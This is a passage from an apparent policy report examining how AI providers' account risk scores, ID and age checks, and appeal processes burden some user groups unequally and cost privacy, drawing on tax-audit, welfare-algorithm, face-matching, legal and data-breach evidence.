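A provider should also be cautious about base rates. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the statistics she had. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that group will seem to offend more. An AI company can make the same error if it checks some users more often than others, as in the earlier example of night workers. It might then treat the higher false positive rate of the more frequently checked group as mathematically unavoidable.

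### What the tax office chose to look for

The strongest evidence of unequal screening comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the study estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then checked this method on taxpayers whose race appeared in other government records.

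Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to face an audit as other taxpayers, a range that reflects the uncertainty in estimating race. The IRS audited only 0.54 percent of taxpayers overall, so most Black taxpayers never faced an audit, but their audit rate was still 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than that of other taxpayers.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The IRS audits these people more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. That explains only part of the gap, because among claimants, Black taxpayers were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to be audited.

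Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, even though Black claimants didn't owe more unreported tax. They used nearly 72,000 audits of people the IRS had chosen at random, which show how much tax people underreport when nobody has singled them out.

Much of the disparity came from what the IRS had chosen to look for. Its main program for auditing these claimants targeted people who had claimed too much credit, and Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. The people who underreported the most tax were disproportionately non-Black. They tended to have business income and to hide so much of it that they seemed poor enough to qualify for the credit.

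In simulations, the IRS would have reversed the gap by auditing the same number of claimants but targeting those with the largest total underreporting. Black claimants would have faced fewer audits than other claimants, and the IRS would have found more unpaid tax. Each audit would have cost more, though, because business income is harder to check than a claim about a child.

AI companies must choose what a risk score predicts. The easiest outcome to predict is whether an account will trigger the content filter again. A score trained to predict this will tend to flag people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as penetration testers. A score trained to predict confirmed harm would be closer to what the company cares about, but there would be far fewer examples to train it on. Changing what the score predicts could help these legitimate users more than adjusting the cut-off afterwards.

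Elzayn and colleagues also found that the choice of target didn't fully explain the gap. It was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would imply, possibly because the available data predicted compliance less well for Black taxpayers. A score based on account history could also be less accurate for people who share devices, since their histories combine several people's activity.

### Dutch attempts to detect welfare fraud

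The Netherlands has seen some of the worst effects of automated fraud screening. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how an algorithm played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned.

The scandal shows how much damage false accusations can do when a government acts on them at scale. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a risk score alone, because officials also had to decide to pursue the families. Losing an AI account is also far less serious than being accused of benefit fraud.

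Lighthouse Reports found that a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam ranked people partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Fluency is probably one of the most reliable proxies for migrant background, so a rule about it can single out migrants without mentioning them. Writing style could act as a similar proxy in a score for AI access.

Amsterdam tried to do better with its Smart Check tool. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the tool helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The register lists three assessments of it, including one on data protection.

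Amsterdam revised its model after it gave biased results in testing, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). Some biases remained in a pilot with real applications, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The register lists September 2023 as the end date.

Amsterdam's experience is a useful warning because the city tried hard to be fair. Correcting a model on past cases doesn't guarantee that its errors will be balanced among new applicants, who may differ from earlier ones. The pilot was also useful because the city found the problem and stopped.

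In the Pulitzer Center's account, de Koning saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to recipients' rights. After the failed pilot, AI companies can't assume that removing obvious bias in testing will be enough. The failure doesn't prove de Zwart right, though, because a better model might have passed.

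### Face checks can widen the gap

A wrongly flagged user may have to clear the flag with a face check, which compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The check can also mistakenly accept the wrong person (a *false match*) or reject the document's real owner (a *false non-match*). False non-matches are the greater concern for honest users because they can keep them out of their accounts.

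The US standards agency NIST tests face-matching software on people of different sexes, age groups and regions of birth. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency sets each algorithm's threshold to allow about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The rate for a particular group can be higher or lower at the same threshold. False matches occur mainly because two people have similar faces, even in excellent photos, so better cameras would do little to prevent them.

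NIST points out that which of the two errors matters more depends on how a company uses the software. A strict threshold stops more thieves from using stolen passports but rejects more real owners (false non-matches). Users can therefore tell who has the most trouble regaining access only if the provider publishes false non-match rates by group.

Evidence of group differences is clearer in age estimation, where software guesses someone's age from a photo. In NIST's 2014 evaluation, the best algorithm was off by 4.3 years on average and came within five years of the true age for 67 percent of people. ID Tech Wire's *No Clear Winner in NIST Age Estimation Assessment* reports on a later test that used about 11.5 million photos, including police mug shots and webcam images from border crossings. Accuracy had improved since 2014, but the software still made larger errors on women's faces than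 on men's. Accuracy also varied with age, region of birth and image quality.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest age estimation algorithms NIST had tested, so the older results may exaggerate the problems users face now.

An error of a few years matters most to young adults. If the software underestimates age by four years, a 20-year-old may fail the check, but a 45-year-old will still pass. The 20-year-old could use an identity document instead if they have one and the provider accepts it.

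Small inequalities can multiply when one check follows another. Suppose a provider wrongly flags 1 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, and 2 percent of the flagged users in the first group can't pass the face check, compared with 6 percent in the second. For every 100,000 legitimate users in each group, 20 in the first and 120 in the second lose access for good. People in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged and, once flagged, three times as likely to fail the face check, so they are six times as likely to lose their accounts.

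### US law since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a law that Congress passed, so this order's effects have depended on each agency and the laws it enforces.

In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. It argues that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids only intentional discrimination, and that disparate-impact rules push organizations to consider race in order to avoid liability. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private individuals from suing under those provisions, so the change mainly ended government enforcement.

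Other agencies followed. The Department of Education (2026) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists a similar change at the Department of Transportation. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025), the federal employment commission no longer pursues disparate impact cases.

In housing, the federal government proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact rule. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, explains that landlords still face disparate-impact liability because courts have recognized it under the Fair Housing Act. In lending, a rule that omits disparate impact took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and others have challenged it in court, with deadlines for written arguments running until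 January 2027.

None of these areas includes buying access to a chatbot. If OpenAI wrongly restricts a programmer's subscription, it isn't acting as her employer, landlord or lender. The federal retreat therefore changes little for AI customers directly, because they already had little protection from disparate impact.

The closest federal law is Title II of the Civil Rights Act, which covers *public accommodations*, meaning businesses that serve the public. According to Congress Docket's summary of a bill, the law now covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and the bill would add online service providers. Lawyers' Committee (2019), a report by a civil rights organization, argued that existing laws didn't protect people from discrimination on online platforms. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner, Inc.* (2003), a customer argued that an online chat room was a public accommodation,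 but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that it wasn't.

Federal law can offer customers less protection than they might expect, even in physical businesses. *The Customer Caste*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that courts have allowed businesses to treat customers unequally in many ways, such as following shoppers around a store because of their race.

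Disability law may reach further because it requires businesses open to the public to modify policies that limit disabled people's access. This could help someone who can't complete a live selfie because of a disability. But Anderson and Zhu (2024) report in *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services* that courts disagree about whether the law covers websites.

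### State law and the problem of proof

Some states still enforce disparate-impact rules. NFHA (2026), a statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance, reports that 14 state attorneys general affirmed in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections. Their guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, but again not most AI subscriptions.

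A Colorado law would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. The AI company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. The Department of Justice argued in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* that the law would unconstitutionally require companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

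*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) explains that the new law drops the duties on discrimination and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and government services. It doesn't list access to an AI model, although someone who loses access might need the model for their job.

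New Jersey may offer AI customers the best chance to challenge unequal burdens. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) bar unjustified disparate impact in public accommodations, and its *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) applies the state's discrimination law to automated tools that such businesses use. The rules don't address whether a chatbot counts as a public accommodation, so a court might have to decide.

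If it does, a case would proceed in three steps:

1. The customer shows that the policy has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The company shows that the policy is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose.
3. The customer shows that a less discriminatory policy would achieve the same purpose.

Preventing cyberattacks would probably count as a legitimate purpose. The company might have more trouble showing that it needs a particular signal, such as night-time use, when nobody has published evidence that the signal predicts misuse.

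But the customer could fail at the first step, because New Jersey requires empirical evidence, not just anecdotes. A Russian programmer could collect dozens of complaints from other Russians and still not know what share of Russian customers had lost their accounts, or how that compares with the share among other customers. Only the company can calculate those figures, and it may not have tried.

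### Is scoring fairer than restricting everyone?

Chouldechova defends risk scores despite their flaws. She cites a large body of research in which data-driven tools tended to be more accurate than professional judgement, and argues for improving the tools rather than abandoning them. That research doesn't concern AI misuse, but it is a good reason not to assume that staff relying on intuition would treat users more fairly.

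Scoring can also spare people a much broader restriction. Suppose 10,000 honest biologists want help with virology, 8,000 from one group and 2,000 from another. A blanket ban blocks all of them. A risk score might instead wrongly block 1 percent of the first group (80 people) and 3 percent of the second (60 people). The second group is still treated worse than the first, but 1,940 of its members can now get help. It would be perverse to block them again just to make the rates equal.

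Blanket restrictions can have unequal effects too. The June 2026 order against foreign nationals led Anthropic to cut every customer off from two models, but the loss was presumably worse for people who used them for work than for those who used them to plan dinner. An identity check for every user would exclude people without a passport.

This is a strong defence of scoring when the only alternative is to block everyone, but providers often have other options. Anthropic greatly reduced biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by retraining its content classifier, and it did not report adding any account-level rule to do so. A provider that can make a similar improvement shouldn't defend an unequal score by comparing it with a ban.

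A blanket restriction also annoys so many customers that the company has a commercial reason to fix it, whereas a risk score can concentrate the same kind of mistake on a few people who are easier to ignore. De-risking by banks shows the danger, since migrants who lose a money-transfer service have little influence over the banks that stopped serving it.

It is fairer to compare the score with and without its most troublesome signal. Suppose a provider has 900,000 legitimate daytime users, 100,000 legitimate night-time users and 100 misusers. It tests its score once with a signal for night-time use and once without it, adjusting the cut-off each time.

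| | With the signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime users wrongly flagged | 9,000 (1%) | 11,700 (1.3%) |
| Night-time users wrongly flagged | 3,000 (3%) | 1,300 (1.3%) |
| Misusers caught | 90 | 88 |

Dropping the signal increases the total number of wrongful flags by 1,000 and lets two more misusers through. If those two are likely to send spam, the provider should probably drop the signal. If they might be working on a pathogen, the provider has a reason to keep it, but should then restrict only requests about pathogens.

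## What scoring and verification cost in privacy

Even a risk score that treats every group alike needs records about all users to pick out a few. To score the night-shift nurse who asked how a toxin affects the heart, the provider has to collect facts such as when she is online and what connection she uses. From these it can infer things she never disclosed, such as that she works nights, or wrongly conclude that she is a teenager. If it then asks for her passport, it can link her legal name to her conversations, including any about her own health. As long as the records exist, a court could demand them, the company could find a new use for them, or a thief could steal them.

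These four privacy losses need different remedies. If the provider deleted its copy of her passport after a day, a thief would have little to steal, but the provider might still know her name. Never asking for the passport would avoid that, but the provider could still work out when she sleeps.

### Intrusion without a reader

Software can compute a score without anyone reading a conversation, which protects users' privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey experiment with 300 ChatGPT users in the US, 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive data. Most of them would presumably rather have a classifier process their account of a divorce than have an employee read it.

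A score can intrude on privacy by creating new information. Two months of login times can suggest that a user has changed jobs, moved to another continent or had a baby, even though a single login at 4 a.m. means little. The provider then holds a guess about her private life that she didn't supply and probably can't see, and it may restrict her account because of it. If no person reviews the guess, the company probably won't notice if it's wrong.

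### Why account scores need longer records

A provider that checks each request separately can discard a question once it has made a decision, but an account-level rule works only if the provider keeps some information about the account's earlier activity.

| Rule | What the provider must remember | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Block a harmful request | Nothing | Not at all |
| Restrict accounts under 30 days old | The date the account opened | 30 days |
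| Restrict an account after five flags in a week | The date of each flag | One week |
| Notice a change in someone's habits | Login times, devices and locations | Weeks or months |
| Spot a harmful project split into small requests | The requests, or summaries of them | As long as the project lasts |

The rules about new accounts and repeated flags need only a few dates, so they don't justify keeping whole conversations. Detecting split-up projects requires far more data, and AI companies care a great deal about doing so. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

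On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers who had zero data retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. A provider that doesn't store the prompts can't connect these attempts.

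Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic discussed the rule with more than 100 enterprise customers, then changed course in September. The company planned to store the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer and, in the meantime, let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

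OpenAI had announced a similar design two weeks earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI staff can't read the conversations, even flagged ones. This removes much of the intrusion, but if a drug company's account sets off a severe biology alert, for example, OpenAI still learns something about the company's research.

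Neither announcement offers this protection to people with ordinary subscriptions. Anthropic said its June rule did not affect consumer plans because it already retained those users' conversations. Large companies could refuse to buy the new models until the terms improved, but individual subscribers have much less bargaining power.

A mistaken flag can also make the provider keep a record longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted consumer chats from its storage within 30 days. But if its automated systems have flagged a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If a classifier misreads the nurse's question in December 2026, Anthropic could keep her text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033, apparently even if she deletes the chat that night. Anthropic doesn't mention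 a shorter period for mistaken flags.

Scores outlast conversations for business customers too. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

### Who holds the passport

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the handling of documents to outside companies, but the terms vary with the purpose of the check.

| | OpenAI age check | Anthropic age check | Anthropic identity check |
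|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the ID or selfie | Persona | Yoti | Persona |
| What the AI company receives | Date of birth or an age prediction | Pass or fail | Access to the records on Persona's platform |
| When the images are deleted | Within 7 days of verification | As soon as the age is checked | No period given on the help page |
| Can the AI company see them for an appeal? | No | No | Yes |

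The Yoti check reveals the least. OpenAI receives a little more, although it lets users cover their ID number before they upload a document. Its seven-day promise applies only to age checks, not to the ID documents it requests in its cybersecurity program and from organizations that use its API.

Anthropic's identity check creates the strongest link between a person and their conversations. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images, train models on them or share them for marketing, and that it sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, so someone investigating a user could ask Anthropic for both the conversations and proof of who wrote them.

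Verification reveals less new information about many paying customers, because the company already has a name from their payment card. It reveals more about someone who uses a free account with an anonymous email address to ask about an abusive partner or an illness they have told nobody about.

Besides an image of the document, Anthropic's privacy policy covers dates of birth, ID numbers, photos or videos, the outcome of the check and *facial geometry templates*, which are measurements that software uses to compare a selfie with an ID photo, according to CyberInsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that an Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect biometric data without proper consent. Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021. The law's strictness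 is justified because people can't replace their face the way they can replace a stolen password.

Quick deletion protects users from data theft but makes mistakes harder to investigate. If Persona wrongly rejects a passport and then deletes the image, nobody can re-examine it, and the owner has to upload it again. Keeping the image until the appeal deadline would be a reasonable compromise if that deadline is short.

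### Paying for the provider's mistake

Users whom the provider misjudges often have to hand over more data to correct the error. When ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, it does so based on months of usage data the adult has already given OpenAI. The adult may then have to show Persona their face, their driving licence or both, while adults judged correctly don't have to show anything.

The same thing can happen to a business under OpenAI's new monitoring design. Because OpenAI can't read a flagged conversation, a customer who wants to explain that the work was legitimate may have to share some of the content the design was meant to protect. Sharing is at least voluntary, and the customer can decide what to reveal.

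### What thieves have taken

The best-documented theft of appeal records involved the chat platform Discord, which said in October 2025 that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have been exposed. A vendor had used the photos "to review age-related appeals", according to a Discord statement quoted by The Record. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026), an opinion article, says these users had submitted their IDs after automated age estimates wrongly flagged them as possible minors. For these users, appealing may have caused more harm than the wrong estimate.

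The number of exposed ID photos is disputed. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million, and that Discord said they were inflating the figures to extort money. Both sides had reasons to misstate the number, so 70,000 is best read as the number Discord admits. It is also unclear who lost the photos. Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support company. According to Proton, 5CA denied both that hackers had broken into its systems and that it handled government IDs for Discord.

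A far larger breach became public in 2026, though nothing links it to an AI company. Krebs on Security's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026) describes a criminal website offering scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. The evidence pointed to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs mainly in person, at places such as cannabis shops. The company confirmed a breach in which hackers may have accessed customer data (Markovic, *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web*, 2026).

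Besides names and addresses, the stolen scans revealed when people had handed over their licences. The reporter found his licence on the site with a timestamp from a day in June 2025 when he had rented a car. His mother's scan was timestamped within seconds of his because they had handed over their licences together. An AI company's verification records could similarly show a thief when a person came under suspicion, even if the thief never got the person's conversations.

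Persona, which checks IDs for both OpenAI and Anthropic, had a much less serious exposure in February 2026. Researchers found nearly 2,500 files on a publicly accessible server. The files were for reading the code behind the company's web pages, though The Next Web called them "Persona data", which could suggest that people's documents had leaked. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), by Persona's director of security, explains that an engineer had left the files on a test site created 12 days earlier, and that the site held no customer data. Harris has an obvious interest in saying so, but the researchers' published findings were also about the code. No theft of users' documents from Persona appears to have been reported.

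According to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, the files described 269 kinds of check that Persona can run, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press about terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that these are options and that a client checking ages wouldn't need them all. OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification help pages don't list which options the companies use, so a user can't tell whether a request for a passport also starts a background search.

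Short deletion periods limit what a thief can take in one break-in. Suppose a verification company checks 1,000 people a day. A thief who breaks in once finds about 7,000 documents if the company deletes them after seven days, and 365,000 if it keeps them for a year. But a thief who keeps access for a year and copies each document as it arrives gets all 365,000 either way. The sellers of the driving licences claimed to have done this for more than a year, and their stock grew by nearly 400,000 in one day while the reporter was watching.

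### Lawful questions that people stop asking

Fear of being watched can also harm people without any breach, by stopping them from reading or asking about lawful subjects. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*. Much of the evidence concerns government surveillance, particularly around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies.

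Penney's *Chilling Effects* found a statistically significant drop in traffic to sensitive Wikipedia articles after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Common Dreams (2016) reports a 20 percent drop for articles on terrorism, particularly those that mentioned car bombs, the Taliban or al-Qaeda.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. US searches fell by about 5 percent for terms that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the government, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Among America's main trading partners, searches also fell on average for personal terms such as "eating disorder", which intelligence agencies are unlikely to care about.

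Both studies track totals, so they can't show who stopped reading or whether those people found the information elsewhere. Other news in 2013 may also have affected interest in terrorism. An experiment can control for such events better. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran one with a representative sample and found that automated monitoring of people's data caused them to censor themselves.

Studies of age-check laws for pornography come closer to measuring the effect of demanding ID. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared US states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of other states. Three months later, searches for the largest compliant site were down 51 percent, and searches for a noncompliant one were up 48 percent. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* followed individual users and found that total time on adult sites fell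 by only about 10 percent. About 50 of every 100 hours people had spent on the top sites were on sites that never restricted access, and 30 continued through VPNs.

These results are weaker evidence of reluctance to show ID than they seem, because some of the biggest sites responded by blocking everyone in the affected states. They do show that many people avoid a barrier when they can. This is a problem for AI companies, because a user who turns on a VPN for privacy may get a higher risk score.

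Evidence about chatbots is thinner. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads users to censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses, but doesn't measure the effect. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share a chatbot account. Some avoided topics or toned down their prompts, and others opened separate free accounts for personal questions. They were worried about the people they shared with, not the provider. Still, opening a separate account for personal questions is another sensible precaution that a risk score could count against a user.

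Nobody appears to have measured how many lawful questions people withhold from an AI company because of risk scores or ID checks. These unasked questions could matter more than wrongful blocks. Suppose users have a million lawful but sensitive questions a day, they decide not to ask 5 percent of them, and the provider wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. The provider would block 9,500 questions, and users would withhold 50,000. The 5 percent comes from the search study and may be far too high or too low for chatbots. Whatever the true figure, the provider's statistics would not include the withheld questions, because unasked questions leave no record.

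### Proving one fact at a time

Some of these costs are avoidable, because a provider rarely needs everything that a passport contains. The simplest alternative is to prove a *single attribute*, such as being over 18. On Claude, someone who already uses Yoti's app can do this in three steps:

1. The user proves their age to Yoti, for instance with an identity document.
2. When Claude asks for an age check, the user shares only the "over 18" attribute from the app.
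3. Anthropic receives a pass and never sees a name or date of birth.

Users still have to trust the company that holds the original information. Depending on the design, that company may also learn which services they use.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can hide that as well. An issuer, such as a government, checks the user's passport once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. Later, a website asks whether the user was born on or before December 5, 2008. The phone computes a proof that the issuer signed the credential and that the date of birth on it is early enough. The website checks the proof with the issuer's public key, without having to involve the issuer, and learns only that the answer is yes. If the phone makes a fresh proof each time, two websites can't use the proofs to tell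 that they have the same visitor.

The European Union has introduced an age-checking app that works on this principle. Kolas reports that a security consultant, Paul Moore, claimed to have hacked a public version in less than two minutes. A fault in an app doesn't mean the mathematics is wrong, but users depend on both. Kolas' stronger objection is that somebody still has to check an identity document at the start, and thieves can attack that step instead.

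Neither method does much to keep banned users from coming back, and keeping them out is the main argument for know-your-customer checks. One person can prove they are over 18 on a hundred accounts. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a credential to address this. An issuer confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives them one. The applicant's device creates a different pseudonym for each service. A person's pseudonym on Claude would always be the same, so Anthropic could recognize a returning user. Even with the issuer's help, though, Anthropic couldn't learn the user's name or match the pseudonym to the one they use on ChatGPT.

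If Anthropic banned a pseudonym, its owner couldn't get a new one from the same issuer. To run the nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic banned in one Alibaba pool, Alibaba would have needed credentials from nearly 5,000 people, or fewer if some people got credentials from several issuers. People can sell or lend credentials, so this would be possible, but about as hard as finding 5,000 people willing to lend their passports. Honest users wouldn't have to give Anthropic their names.

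This strength could hurt anyone the provider bans by mistake. Today, the nurse could open another account, even if the rules forbid it. With a personhood credential, she would stay locked out until somebody overturned the ban.

| | Single attribute | Zero-knowledge proof of age | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it show what a user intends? | No | No | No |
| Can it help people without documents? | Sometimes, through a selfie | Only if the issuer accepts other evidence | Only if the issuer accepts other evidence |
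| Does it avoid a first check? | No | No | No |
| Does it make bans harder to escape? | No | No | Yes |

None of them hides what a user types, either. A person who pastes in a CV or describes a rare illness may identify themselves no matter how well the credential protects their name.

Wybitul proposed requiring a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive biology answers, but worried that this would tie real names to requests. Zero-knowledge proofs could still solve that problem, because a virologist could show that she holds a valid certificate without revealing which one. The provider would then find it harder to report her if she turned out to be dangerous, so it might want a sealed record that a court could open, which would give up some of the privacy.

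AI companies have so far made little use of these alternatives in their misuse checks. Anthropic accepts an attribute from Yoti's app for its age check, but its identity check still requires a physical document.

### Fewer documents, more watching

Behavioral scoring spares most people from showing documents. In the earlier age prediction example, ChatGPT had 900 million adult users, and all of them would have to send ID if OpenAI checked everyone's. If its score mistakes 1 percent of adults for minors, nine million have a reason to send ID, and the other 891 million don't have to give Persona anything. Scoring is clearly better for anyone mainly worried about stolen passports.

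It is worse for anyone mainly worried about inference, because the score covers every user, including the 891 million. Users can refuse to upload a passport and know what they are withholding, but they can't easily keep their habits out of the score.

Where OpenAI's age check is available, adults can end age prediction by verifying their age. Verification does not end misuse scoring in the same way. Google DeepMind's plan would keep monitoring people after vetting them, and members of Anthropic's cyber program remain bound by its usage policy. A penetration tester who uploads a passport to keep working therefore hands over the document and is still monitored.

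## Notice, explanation and appeal

OpenAI can refuse access to a penetration tester even after she uploads a passport, and it might not tell her why. To get a mistake corrected, she needs to know that she has been restricted and why, in enough detail to respond. She also needs to reach someone who can lift the restriction, and to get an answer before she loses the job she wanted the model for. Even a good appeal process doesn't help a programmer if the provider sends his requests to an older model without telling him, because he will blame the model and never appeal.

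### What the companies promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "May notify" users of enforcement | Warns users about prompts it thinks break its rules, and shows organizations on hold at login |
| Reason | May give "details and reasons" | Lists general grounds for bans, without promising to name the one that applied |
| Review | Link in the notice, or an appeal form | Appeal form, or a "Request a review" button for an organization on hold |
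| Failed identity check | No retries or appeals for cybersecurity access, according to support staff | Several attempts, then a help form |
| Time | "As promptly as possible" | No target, and a warning of longer waits than normal |

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) contains its commitments on notice and reasons, along with a promise to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. The word "may" weakens the commitment on notice. OpenAI evidently expects some people to lose an account without getting an email, because it has separate instructions for them. API customers get clearer notice, because a request that OpenAI stops on cybersecurity grounds returns the error code "cyber_policy", which names the type of rule.

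The reasons users receive vary in detail. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a forum user quotes a notice that mentioned only activity "not permitted under our policies", which could mean anything from malware to a shared password. In *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"*, the user knew the type of accusation. A security researcher who knew this could send a client's written permission.

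OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* appears to contain the only target either company gives for review times. OpenAI aims to review appeals within 10 business days but allows more time for complex cases. A seven-day API suspension could end before such a review is finished.

A company can answer an appeal quickly and still not explain its decision. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan reports that OpenAI rejected an appeal in less than 24 hours, named no violation and refused to consider another appeal.

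Anthropic reduces the harm of a wrongful ban by letting banned users on consumer plans log in to export their data, although it may limit the export depending on the violation. A novelist, for example, could recover a draft while waiting for an answer to an appeal.

### Refused after the identity check

In 2026, several people reported on OpenAI's forum that the company had refused them trusted access for cybersecurity after they completed Persona's identity check. People with problems are more likely to post in these threads, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

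*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a user who worked for a large company and already belonged to Anthropic's equivalent program. The user reported passing Persona's check, but OpenAI then told them that either it couldn't verify their identity or their account was ineligible, and suggested contacting support. Support replied that it could neither override nor explain the result, and that the process did not allow retries or appeals. Yet the application page kept inviting the user to retry, and a colleague reportedly got in after several attempts on different devices.

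Another applicant, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had kept browser logs showing that OpenAI's system listed the account as eligible before the check and recorded the verification as "failed" afterwards. The applicant accepted that Persona might have rejected the documents, and asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly. Support replied that it couldn't override results or disclose reasons.

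A company can reasonably keep the final say over whom it trusts with dangerous capabilities, but refusing to check for a clerical error is much harder to defend.

Some refusals may have simple explanations. In the thread *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, one application failed before Persona had examined any document. That user had a free account, and OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan. If this was the reason, OpenAI could have explained it in one sentence of the error message without helping any attacker. The plan requirement can't explain every complaint in the thread, because paying subscribers also reported problems and some users had lost access that OpenAI had previously approved.

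### When the company finds its own mistake

OpenAI can reverse mistakes quickly when it finds them itself. In June 2026, OpenAI said on its status page that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". According to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the status updates, the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes on June 5. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners, who didn't have to prove anything.

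Some users who appealed individually seem to have had a harder time. A support reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* said OpenAI might have processed one user's appeal before it rolled out the broader fix. The reply dated the mass suspension to July 5, a month later than the status updates did. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation despite the bug.

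Users can also blame a ban on the wrong incident. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, a user attributed their ban to a known fault and quoted a rejection that ruled out further requests. The user had not been told a specific reason for the ban and had little evidence of its cause except the date. But OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes the fault that day as a problem with subscriptions, not bans, so the ban may have been correct.

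### What the appeal figures can show

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

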